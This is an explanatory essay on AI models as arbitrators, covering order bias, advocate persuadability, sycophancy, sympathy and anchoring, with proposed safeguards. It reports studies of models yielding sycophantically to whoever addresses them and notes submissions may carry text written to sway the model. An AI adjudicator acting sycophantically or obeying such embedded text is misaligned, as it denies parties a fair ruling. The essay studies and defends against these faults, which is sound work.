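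### Running the dispute in both orders

Telling the model to ignore the order is not enough. Lukassen and colleagues included that instruction in their prompt, and all eight decision models were still biased. Developers can also train a model to give the same verdict in both orders, as the survey of reward modeling describes, but the parties to a dispute would have to trust that the training had worked.

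A service could choose the order at random for each case. This costs nothing and stops claimants as a group from gaining an advantage, but an individual owner could still lose because of the order chosen. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the trial by Suttle and Lillis, the random order would have decided 21 of the 116 disputes.

The better remedy is to run every dispute in both orders and compare the verdicts. The café file contains the contractor's statement, the owner's answer and the contractor's reply, so simply reversing the documents would put the reply before the answer it responds to. The software could instead group the contractor's statement and reply together, then swap that group with the owner's answer. It also has to repeat the whole process for each order, because if it writes the summaries in one order and swaps only the final step, any slant in them can affect both verdicts.

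A verdict that stays the same when the two sides are presented in the opposite order can still be wrong. Shaik and colleagues checked such verdicts against known correct answers and found that their small judge models were right only 60% to 69% of the time.

Combining the results from both orders usually improves accuracy a little. When Mukherjee and Sitaram averaged the two orders for 50 judges on eight sets of comparisons, mean accuracy rose from 57.7% to 62.5%. On one set, designed so that the worse answer looked better, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 45.6% because averaging removed a position bias that had partly hidden a bias towards longer answers.

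### When the two verdicts disagree

Research on chatbots usually follows the rule Soumik describes, which is to keep the verdict if it is the same in both orders and otherwise record a tie. An adjudicator can't leave the result as a tie, because it has to decide who gets the $18,000. Splitting the money would give $9,000 to a party that may deserve nothing, and would reward anyone who could make a weak claim look like a close case.

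More runs might break the tie. Suppose the contractor wins 70% of runs when its statement comes first and 50% when it comes second. With an equal number of runs in each order, it would win 60% overall, and so win the case under a majority rule. Neither side gains from its position, because each goes first equally often. But the service would then be awarding the full sum on a 60–40 split between runs, and the parties should know that.

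Under the legal burden of proof, a claimant normally has to show that its version of the facts is more likely than not, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A service could apply this rule by requiring the claimant to win whichever side is presented first. But the burden of proof resolves doubts about facts, not about what the contract means, and all the appeals that Suttle and Lillis used depended on questions of law.

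Under the rule, claimants would also lose every dispute in which the model's verdict flipped, so an unstable model would look like a strict one. At the rates in that trial, they would lose 18% of disputes this way with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% with GPT-5-nano.

Referral to a person fits arbitration best, at least where a human arbitrator already signs the award. The arbitrator would learn that the verdict depended on the order and would see both drafts. The service should vary which draft comes first, because order strongly affected the human judges in the debate experiment. The amount of work this creates depends on the model. About one hard appeal in nine would need a fresh decision with the best judge in the trial by Suttle and Lillis, but with a judge like Gemma nearly four comparisons in five would, so there would be little point in using it.

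The second run doubles the computing cost, which is small. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, a thousand comparisons cost between $0.31 and $7.28 with the five 2026 language models. Even if a full construction dispute cost a thousand times as much as one of those comparisons, a second run with the most expensive model would add only about $7 to a filing fee of $2,500. The arbitrator's time on disputes whose outcome changes between the two runs would cost far more.

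Researchers who score chatbots in bulk have looked for ways to avoid judging every pair a second time in reverse order. Ayyagari suggests reversing only the pairs that are nearly tied. Repeating the same order won't reliably identify those pairs, since the judges that Shaik and colleagues tested never changed a verdict on repetition but often did when the order was reversed.

Shaik and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to predict flips from a model's internal activity just before it gives its verdict. Given one pair that flips and one that doesn't, the classifier picked out the one that flips 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. It needs access to the model's internals, which an arbitration service that rents a closed model doesn't have. In a dispute over $18,000, it would save a few dollars but would miss some of the flips.

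## How the skill of each side's advocate changes the verdict

All 20 AI judges in Suttle and Lillis's study ruled for some advocates more often than for others, even though each advocate argued for both parties in turn. Average persuadability ranged from 0.08 for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning to 0.20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning. The stronger advocate in each judge's most unequal pair won between 63% and just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. For most judges, that pair was GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, an older model from the same company.

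### What a score of 0.10 means for a litigant

Suppose the café owner's chance of winning is *x* when the owner has the stronger of two advocates and the contractor has the weaker one, and *y* when the advocates trade places. The stronger advocate argues for each party equally often, so it wins with probability *x* in half of its trials and 1 − *y* in the other half. Its overall win rate is

(*x* + 1 − *y*) / 2 = 1/2 + (*x* − *y*) / 2.

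Persuadability is the excess over one half, or (*x* − *y*)/2. A score of 0.10 therefore means that a party's chance of winning is 20 percentage points higher with the stronger advocate than with the weaker one. In a dispute over $18,000, that difference is worth $3,600 on average.

The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all averaged near this level, between about 0.10 and 0.13. The score reached 0.41 when DeepSeek 3.1 was the judge, with reasoning switched off and the most unequal pair of advocates. In that case, the better advocate added 81 points, worth about $14,600.

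These scores are averages over many trials, so a score of 0.10 could mean that the advocates decide one case in five and make no difference in the rest, or that they shift the chances by 20 percentage points in every case. The results for individual appeals suggest something in between. Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly favored one party in 13 of the 15 appeals, whoever was arguing, so the advocates mostly strengthened or weakened a preference it already had. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning did so in only eight.

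Claude had a settled preference in those 13 appeals, but it favoured the party that had won in court in only six. This doesn't prove that Claude was wrong, because the real judges had disagreed with each other too. But it shows that a firm AI judge can disagree with a real court about half the time on hard questions.

### Better points or better prose

An adjudicator has to be open to argument, so a score of 0.10 is not a fault in itself. Whether it is one depends on whether the stronger advocates win by making better points or only by writing better.

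To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against a copy of itself and gave only one copy the summary of the real arguments. They tested two advocates, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, with four judges. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight combinations, but it won only 51% to 68% of the time, and just one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. If the contests were independent, eight out of eight would happen by chance once in 256 attempts, but they probably weren't, because the four judges seem to have read the same texts.

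On average across the judges, GPT-4o with the summary won about 61% of the time against GPT-4o without it, compared with 54% for GPT-5.1 in the same test. This is consistent with the weaker advocate having missed points. But giving both advocates the summary did little to narrow the gap between them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the stronger advocate in the most unequal pair won 73% of trials when neither side had the summary and 75% when both did. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the figure fell from 72% to 68%. Much of a strong advocate's advantage therefore seems to come from how it chooses, develops and words its points. Some of that advantage is legitimate, since a clear explanation can show a judge why a point matters.

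The differences between countries are weak evidence that the content of an advocate's arguments matters more than the prose. Persuadability was higher on the American appeals than on the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget, it was 0.20 on American appeals and 0.07 on Irish ones. Models probably know American law better, so the advocates could find more good points and the judges could recognise them, whereas good prose should work equally well in any country. But there were only five appeals from each country, and the American ones may have been more evenly balanced.

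Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to compare arguments. Each graduate read 180 pairs of texts that argued the same side of the same case, and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than would be expected by chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but one graduate put Gemini 3 Pro last and the other put Claude Sonnet 4.5 last. The AI judges must be responding to something in GPT-4o's texts that the graduates did not notice or did not mind. But the graduates agreed too rarely to provide a reliable human standard for calling the AI judges' rankings wrong.

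The number of separate arguments in a submission may also affect the verdict. With all four Qwen judges, the side that made more arguments won significantly more often, up to 59% of the time. With both versions of Gemini 3 Pro, it won less often, as little as 43% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the arguments, and its counts are rough. When two research assistants counted the arguments in 50 texts by hand, they gave the same number only once. If the pattern is real, an advocate who knows which model will decide the case could improve the odds of winning by adding arguments for a Qwen judge or cutting them for Gemini, without changing the merits of the case.

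Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of a law also did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. This may reflect sound judging, because advocates may turn to purpose when the wording is against them. GPT-5.1 relied mainly on purpose in 36% of its submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the other three advocates, and this choice of arguments may be part of what makes it a good advocate.

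### Hearing one side and hearing both

Suttle and Lillis tested what happens when only one party argues. They first had each judge decide from the facts and the legal question alone. They then presented an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result, either in a fresh prompt with the facts or as a user reply in the original conversation, which still contained the judge's earlier answer.

| AI judge | Average persuadability, both sides heard | Changed answer, fresh prompt | Changed answer, continued conversation |
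|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger budget | 0.10 | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, smaller budget | 0.13 | 18% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 0.13 | 29% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 0.19 | 76% | 59% |
| Mistral Small | 0.12 | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 82% | 77% |

(The first column is for advocates who had not seen the summary of the original arguments.)

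Mistral Small and GPT-5-nano looked about as firm as the large models when both sides argued, but both usually accepted an unopposed argument. Their low scores in the two-sided trial probably mean that both arguments persuaded them and they could not tell which was stronger. The large models held their positions much better in a fresh prompt, and some of the changes they made were probably noise.

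When shown their own earlier answers, the Claude models changed their answers far more often, while GPT-5.1 became slightly less likely to change its answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude models' changes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is addressing it.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a test in which one user pushes in one direction can show whether a model gives way but not why. The fresh prompt adds a comparison that such a test lacks. The same advocate made the same kind of argument in both set-ups, so the argument's quality can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 44 to 48 percentage points more often in conversation.

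If a service passed a party's correction of its summary to the model as a user's reply to the model's own text, it would recreate the set-up in which Claude gave way. GPT-5.1 did not show this weakness, but a service using it could acquire the weakness just by switching models. It is safer to put both sides' comments in a fresh prompt.

### Siding with whoever asks

Chatbots often hear about a quarrel from only one of the people in it. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In each conflict, the forum had sided with the person who posted. GPT-4o rewrote the story from the other person's point of view, and the models judged both versions. In 48% of the conflicts, on average, a model told both people that they were not at fault. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 22% for GPT-5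 and 68% for the small Llama 3 8B.

A model might excuse both people for reasons other than sycophancy. It may rarely blame anyone, or the two versions of a story may stress different facts. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompts in the third person, GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and that of a large Llama model stayed about the same. Much of the problem may therefore be that the model was given only one side, whether in the first or third person.

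The software around a model makes a large difference to how often it excuses both people in a conflict. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test on 1,000 conflicts with newer models, using both the consumer apps and the direct connection that developers use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash excused both people in 82% of conflicts through the developer connection but in 43% through the app. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24 points higher in the app than through the developer connection. An arbitration service therefore has to test its finished product, because results for the underlying model may not apply to it.

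Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, ran a test closer to real adjudication. They wrote 60 disputes over matters such as loans, inheritance and shared property, with an account from each party. The model always saw both accounts, one labeled "my side" and the other "their side", and had to choose between them. Only the order and the labels changed.

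Hearing both parties did not remove the bias. For GPT-4.1, the "my side" label raised a party's log-odds of being picked (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 9.3 on average. In an evenly balanced dispute, that shift would raise the party's chance of winning from about 1% to about 99%. For a small Qwen model, the shift was 16.1. Both are older models and had to answer in one word without reasoning first, so current systems may do better.

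Instructing the models not to favour the user worked poorly. GPT-4.1 became significantly biased against the user instead, and the Qwen model remained strongly biased whatever the instruction. Christian and Mazor then tried blinding the model to which party was the user. They replaced the labels with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", and gave the dispute to a fresh copy of the model. When they showed the copy's verdict to the original model, GPT-4.1 followed it 79% of the time, but more readily when the verdict favoured the user. The blinded copy should therefore make the decision. An arbitration service can arrange this easily, because it writes the prompt and does not need to present either party as the user.

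### Unequal lawyers in court

Human judges and juries also reach different results depending on who represents a party. On average, people with lawyers win more often than people without them, though the margin varies widely between types of dispute. Part of the margin comes from selection, since people with strong cases may find lawyers more easily and good lawyers can choose their clients. Studies that assign lawyers at random avoid this problem.

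In Philadelphia, one in five murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer was randomly given a public defender, and the rest got private lawyers appointed by the court. Anderson and Heaton found in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* that, compared with the appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19% and their chance of a life sentence by 62%.

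More legal help does not always change the result. In *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012) randomly offered some Massachusetts tenants facing eviction a lawyer for the whole case and referred others to a "lawyer for the day" scheme. They found no statistically significant difference in the outcomes they studied. Their slides show that the first group received 12.4 hours of lawyers' time per case and the second 1.7. The limited help may have covered the points that mattered most, or the study may have missed a real effect. The slides also describe a second trial, in another court, in which 96% of landlords in the control group had a lawyer but only 11% of tenants did.

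Advocates' results can differ for reasons other than skill. Agan, Freedman and Owens (2017) studied criminal cases in a Texas jurisdiction where court-assigned lawyers got worse results than privately hired ones. The gap came mainly from differences between the cases and from the same lawyers doing worse when the court assigned them than when a client hired them.

None of these figures can be compared directly with a persuadability score, because lawyers find witnesses, negotiate and advise clients to settle, while the AI advocates only wrote 300 words about agreed facts. Suttle and Lillis call for a comparison with senior lawyers and judges. Until such people have judged the same pairs of arguments, nobody can say whether AI judges are more easily swayed by good advocates than human judges are.

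### Two voices against a prior expectation

Having an advocate on each side may also protect a party from a judge who expects it to lose. Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested this idea in 1972 with college students acting as judges. The students had to decide whether a man who used force against an attacker in a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defence. The experimenters first led half of the students to expect that the defendant was guilty. All of the students then heard 50 statements of fact, 25 for each side.

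In the adversary version, a "prosecutor" and a "defence counsel" each read out the 25 statements that helped their side. In the other version, one person read out all 50, still grouped by side. The format made no significant difference to students without a prior expectation. Those who expected guilt convicted significantly more often when they heard everything from one person. The gap was widest halfway through, when the single reader had presented only the statements that pointed to guilt.

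In 1975 the legal scholar Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, accepted the experiment's result but argued that it showed much less than the designers thought. The students never weighed evidence, because they received the facts as established. The experiment also had no correct verdict, so the students who followed their expectation might have been right. In countries without adversary trials, judges question witnesses themselves instead of listening to someone read. Damaska concluded that the experiment was really about closing arguments, and that in close cases two opposing summaries counteract an expectation of guilt better than one person's summary of both sides.

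That narrower finding applies fairly well to an AI adjudicator that works only from documents, since it also reads written summaries and questions nobody. A model can have prior expectations too, for example if most of the contractors in its training data won. But the experiment used students and did not test whether two distinct voices have the same effect on a language model.

Adversary presentation has its own drawbacks. Damaska notes that neither side has a reason to bring out facts that don't help it, so relevant information may never reach the judge. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, suggests that arguing for one side also distorts how lawyers see the evidence, so they may leave some of it out without meaning to.

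### Giving both sides an equal hearing

The cheapest way to narrow the gap between advocates is to give both parties the same drafting tool. In the trial by Suttle and Lillis, the side with the newer chatbot usually won a contest that was otherwise even. A café owner with an old free model could face a contractor with the latest paid one, and a service could remove that difference at little expense. It could also give both sides a list of the legal issues and the usual arguments on each, because the weaker advocate gained more from seeing the original arguments. A tool can't supply evidence, though, so better drafting won't help if the owner never uploads the email about the tiles.

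A right of reply lets a party answer points it did not foresee. If the contractor's specialist cites an appeal decision about emails, the owner can point out that the contract in that case was worded differently. The AI advocates in the trial wrote without seeing each other's arguments, so the results don't show how much a reply would help. It might even widen the gap, because a skilled advocate is also better at rebuttal. Persuasive debaters pose the same problem in AI oversight. Equal turns and word limits would at least stop a party from winning by saying more. Where the contractor files both first and last, as under the American Arbitration Association's rules, letting the owner file a short final answer to new points in the contractor's reply would even this out.

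The right should cover everything the model reads, including any precedent that the software retrieves but neither party cited. A submission may also contain text written to influence the model rather than to argue the merits, and giving the other side all the text the model receives helps expose it.

A neutral restatement deals with polish more directly. Before the adjudicator decides, a separate model rewrites both cases in the same plain style and at similar length, keeping every point and dropping emotional appeals and flourishes. Each party then checks its own version. The rewriting may still drop a good point or add a slant. In the 1972 experiment, a single voice presenting both sides was also less effective at countering a prior expectation. The restatement should therefore keep the two cases separate and clearly labelled, and the adjudicator should still have the originals.

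A service could also run each dispute twice, once with the original submissions and once with the restatements. If the winner changes more often than it does between repeated runs on the same text, either the wording influenced the verdict or the restatement lost something important, and a human arbitrator can compare the texts to find out which. Repeating the Suttle and Lillis trial with every advocate's points restated in the same plain prose would also help to show whether the judges were responding to content or style. If persuadability fell sharply, they had been responding to style.

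## Sympathy, emotional appeals and the framing of facts and figures

A café owner's second mortgage has no bearing on whether an email counts as a written change order, but a judge who reads about it may still want the owner to win. Legal researchers test for this by giving judges the same legal question with either a likeable or an unlikeable party. Since 2025, they have also given some of the same case files to language models.

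### How judges respond to a likeable party

*Emotional Influences on Judges*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, describes how Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie gave sitting judges short hypothetical cases. In one, a man had pasted a forged visa into his genuine Peruvian passport, and the judges had to decide whether this met the statutory definition of forging an identification document. The share who ruled that it did was 44% when he had come to the United States to earn money for his sick daughter and 60% when he had come to hunt for someone who had stolen from a drug cartel.

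The researchers found similar effects in four other cases. One concerned a jail that strip-searched every new inmate. Judges were more willing to strike down the policy when the challenger was a student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime. They knew the ruling would cover all inmates, so this difference is hard to defend as fairness to the individual.

These cases were brief, and the judges did not have to write reasons. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, used a more realistic task. They gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied ammunition, fuel and pay to an allied force that he knew was killing civilians, and the trial court had sentenced him to 27 years for aiding and abetting its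 crimes. The appeal depended on one point of law, whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. The prosecution conceded that he must go free if it did.

The experimenters varied the general and the precedent (*Online Appendix*, 2026). Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who later helped lead a reconciliation commission and whose brief expressed deep regret at the bloodshed. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who later chaired a party called United Serbia. Both generals had given the same help. One precedent rejected the "specific direction" requirement after a long discussion, while the other included it in a definition without discussing it at length.

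The judges upheld the unsympathetic general's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the sympathetic general's. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the general's character. The judges did not mention his character in their written reasons.

That well-known figure comes from only 31 judges, about 15 for each general, so the margin of error is roughly 30 points either way. The generals also differed in nationality, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from remorse.

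The effect was much smaller when the researchers extended the experiment to seven countries. *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reports on 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The unsympathetic general lost nine percentage points more often (p = 0.06). Precedent had an even smaller effect, although the researchers had added a disguised version of the tribunal's real decision on the same facts, which is about as strong as a precedent can be. Judges who read it upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges who read the precedent against the general.

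The nine-point gap includes the original American results. The 29 Americans are about 10% of the pooled sample, so the 45-point gap among them accounts for about 4.4 of the nine points. If each country split its judges evenly between the two generals, the gap among the other 270 judges was only about five points, which could easily be due to chance.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, then tested an ordinary American dispute, giving 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which of two states' laws governed a car accident. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule and others a flexible standard. They also varied which answer the law supported and which party deserved sympathy. They found no evidence of a sympathy effect, and at best weak evidence that the law mattered. With 61 judges, though, the margin of error is about 25 points, so they could easily have missed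 an effect as large as the 16-point gap in the visa case.

Holste and Spamann (2025) argue in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges are likely to generalise to real courts. By that standard, the war crimes and car accident studies deserve more weight than the short cases, and together they suggest that sympathy has a modest effect on rulings of law. Comparisons with AI systems usually start from the 45-point figure, which makes human judges look worse than the larger sample does.

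### The same files given to language models

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o in all four combinations of general and precedent. The model's rulings depended strongly on the precedent and not on which general was appealing, whereas the 31 judges had done the reverse. GPT-4o's results match those of Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, who ran the experiment with 91 students at elite US law schools and found that their decisions followed the law and not their sympathies.

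Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o rule more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would decide and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. Neither approach worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Anthropic's Claude wrote for them and they lightly edited, reports that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

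In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran repeated the car accident case with GPT-5, which applied the law correctly 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. A judge who ignored the law would have scored about 50% if each answer was correct in about half of the files, so the judges' 52% fits Klerman and Spamann's finding that the law barely affected the judges' decisions. Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, but they accept that a flexible standard may leave a judge free to decide differently.

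A perfect score in a case with a clear answer reveals little about close cases. Suppose sympathy lowers the log-odds of ruling against a party by 1. If the model would otherwise rule against that party 99.9% of the time, the figure drops to 99.7%, and a tester would need thousands of runs to notice. If it would otherwise do so 50% of the time, the figure drops to 27%. So an adjudicator could pass the car accident test and still decide a close argument about an email on the basis of the second mortgage. A better test would add sympathetic facts to appeals that divided the real judges, like the appeals Suttle and Lillis used.

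In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that models behave this way because they learn from the "official story" of law, meaning the formal reasoning in published opinions. Judges who feel sorry for a party rarely write that down. A model trained on their opinions would learn that rulings follow from rules and precedents, even where the judges had other motives.

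### Impartiality or poor judgment

Posner and Saran think human judges are probably better than GPT-4o. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their argument that the "apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Posner and Saran's evidence is that GPT-4o decided like the students, who are presumably worse at judging than experienced judges.

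The weak step in this argument is inferring one particular habit from general skill. Judges may be better than students at running a trial or assessing a witness and still be worse at ignoring how likeable a defendant is. Students may also follow precedent closely because they have been practising for exams that reward it.

The argument also assumes that the judges were avoiding a bad outcome. A judge might reasonably think that 27 years is too long for a general who has expressed regret, and the law allows for that at sentencing. But the appeal was about whether his conduct was a crime, and Horvat and Vuković had done the same things. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie warn on The Volokh Conspiracy that relying on sympathy "creates different law for different people". The 45-point gap is an example, and it is hard to see any wisdom in it.

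The case for discretion is stronger where a rule produces a result that nobody intended. Suppose the café contract requires both parties to sign any change order, and the owner emails the contractor to order new tiles and says no paperwork is needed. On a strict reading, the contractor still owes the deduction for lateness. Many legal systems would not let the owner then rely on the missing signature. A judge who reaches that result is applying the law, because the owner's promise, unlike the second mortgage, is part of the merits.

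Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether models can balance legal rules against the justice of a case. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People weighed both considerations, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

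This gives the critics of formalism better support than the war crimes appeal does, because a decision-maker that can only apply the rule or ignore it will mishandle some hard cases. It also means that one line in the prompt can determine which kind of justice the parties get. In arbitration, the parties can usually choose whether the arbitrator must apply the law strictly or may decide by what is fair. A service that uses an AI adjudicator should ask the parties to make the same choice, put their answer in the prompt and show them the wording.

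Models also differ in how they exercise discretion when the law leaves a choice open. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five advanced systems advised whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal came along and the other side could receive full compensation. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Giving advice differs from deciding a case, but the gap shows that models can apply very different views of what a contract is for. The public can at least see and criticise how a judge uses discretion. In his lecture, Posner said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

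### Models that play jurors

Sympathy had little effect on models acting as appeal judges, but the results are more mixed for models acting as jurors. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to write JuryBench, a set of 500 debatable US criminal cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. Twenty models each played 12 jurors, whose assigned views ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each juror decided a case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant expressed remorse, pleaded hardship or justified the act. A legal expert rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0 to 15.

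The statement left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. When it changed a verdict, the change often went against the defendant, and 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average.

| Model playing the jurors | Lighter verdict after statement | Harsher verdict | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| Grok-4.3 | 18.7% | 12.2% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.4% | 7.0% | 85.5% |
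| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% |

Wu did not compare these rates with how often the same juror changes its verdict when the file stays the same, so some of the changes are probably noise. The even split for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is roughly what noise would produce, although a statement that helps some defendants and harms others would produce the same split. Noise can't explain why Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts became lighter almost three times as often as they became harsher, or why Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts became harsher more often than lighter.

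A change of verdict can also be correct, because the statements contain facts as well as emotion. In one case, a woman accused of helping to conceal a murder weapon said she was protecting her family from retaliation. Gemini 3 Flash, playing a juror, convicted her when it was not given this statement and acquitted her when it was. Fear of retaliation may be a legal defence, so a fair adjudicator would have to consider it.

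To isolate the effect of emotion, Wu compared the changes in verdict with the lawyer's ratings of how moving and how remorseful each statement was. A small majority of the models gave lighter verdicts when statements were more moving, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and some others gave harsher ones. Remorse made no clear difference for about half of the models. It counted against the defendant with Grok and a few GPT models, and in many of their explanations the jurors treated regret as an admission. Whether the juror and the defendant had matching backgrounds affected more models than either emotion or remorse did.

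These results don't contradict the war crimes experiment, because the instructions were so different. Wu told each model to decide as a particular person, such as a 28-year-old law firm assistant who had attended protests, and people bring their outlook to a jury. In the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o had to decide an appeal on a point of law. Together, the experiments suggest that a model's indifference to sympathy depends partly on the role the prompt assigns it. An arbitration service therefore has good reason not to give its adjudicator a personality or a life story.

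In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier mock-jury study of a sexual assault trial with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collecting 2,304 responses. On average, the models put the probability of guilt at 64%, compared with 59% for human jurors, but they returned guilty verdicts only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people. The models seem to have required more certainty than people before convicting. They would therefore appear more lenient than people in a test that compared only verdicts, but harsher in one that compared only probabilities.

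Facts that can prejudice a jury also influenced the models. Like the human jurors, they rated guilt as more likely when five people had made allegations than when one had. Most legal systems restrict evidence of past offences because jurors may convict someone for seeming like the kind of person who would offend. The models also rated guilt as more likely when the accuser had reported the assault sooner, which had little effect on the human jurors. It is debatable whether a delay of 5, 20 or 35 years should count, since delay may affect memory but is also common among genuine victims. An adjudicator trained on older text could reflect assumptions about such delays that jurors no longer share.

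### Numbers that pull an award towards them

An irrelevant number can affect a decision even when it arouses no sympathy. People who have just thought about a number give estimates closer to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* describes an experiment in which people called to mind a two-digit number and then said what they would bid for a bottle of wine. Those with numbers from 00 to 19 offered $11.73 on average, and those with numbers from 80 to 99 offered $37.55.

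Anchoring affects judges too. The Law Project summarises experiments with 1,090 judges from the United States, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. An absurd sentencing demand from a prosecutor lengthened sentences by 28%, 50% and 60% in three studies, and a journalist's question lengthened them by 32%. Judges have some reason to move towards a prosecutor's genuine demand, because prosecutors know what sentences similar crimes usually receive. To rule out this explanation, researchers made the demand random. According to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, judges who knew the figure was random still gave sentences of about four months after a low demand and six after a high one.

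In a 2006 study by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, legal professionals rolled dice to determine the prosecution's sentencing demand. Spamann and colleagues cite this study and 2001 experiments on American judges by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich as evidence that anchors affect sentences, and they found the effect again in their own seven-country study. After the appeal, each judge chose a prison term, following instructions that used 10, 25 or 40 years as an example. Judges who saw a larger number tended to give longer sentences. The rank correlation of 0.16 was statistically significant (p < 0.01) but explained less than 3% of the variation. The judges' own views about the crime mattered far more than the example.

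Posner and Saran's experiments can't show whether models share this weakness, because the models only had to decide whether to uphold or reverse a conviction, or which of two states' laws to apply. A model that ignored every plea for sympathy could still award more to a party that asked for more.

To measure anchoring, a tester can run the same file with a low demand *D*₁ and a high demand *D*₂, several times each, and compare the average awards *A*₁ and *A*₂:

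anchoring index = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) / (*D*₂ − *D*₁).

Suppose the café owner asks for $10,000 for the cracked tiles in one file and $40,000 in the other, with the same photographs and repair quotes. If the average award rises from $5,000 to $8,000, the index is the $3,000 rise in the award divided by the $30,000 rise in the demand, or 0.10. The owner gains an average of ten cents for every extra dollar demanded. An index of zero means that the demand had no effect on the average award, and an index of one means that the award rose by as much as the demand. If the index is clearly above zero, exaggerating raises the award, and an experienced litigant would soon learn to do it.

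The way a party describes the facts can have a similar effect without any invented number. The owner might write that the contractor finished "nearly a month late", and the contractor might write that the work ran "three days over, apart from the wait for the tiles". Both descriptions fit a 24-day delay in which 21 days were due to the tiles. But the contractor assumes, without saying so, that the wait doesn't count, which is the question the adjudicator has to answer.

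### Keeping irrelevant facts and figures away from the adjudicator

The simplest safeguard is to remove irrelevant material before the adjudicator reads the file. This works better for a model than for a person. A judge who rules a settlement offer inadmissible has usually seen the amount and must try to ignore it. A service can have one model remove the offer, then give the file to a fresh copy of the adjudicator, which never sees the amount. It could also remove insurance limits and statements about hardship.

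Deciding what is irrelevant is itself a legal ruling. For example, an owner's second mortgage should not affect what an email means, but it could matter if the owner asked for time to pay. The safest course is to remove only what the rules clearly exclude, show both parties each deletion, and let them object before the case goes ahead. For doubtful items, the service could run the dispute repeatedly with and without the material. If the winner changes more often than random variation would explain, a person could decide whether the material belongs in the file.

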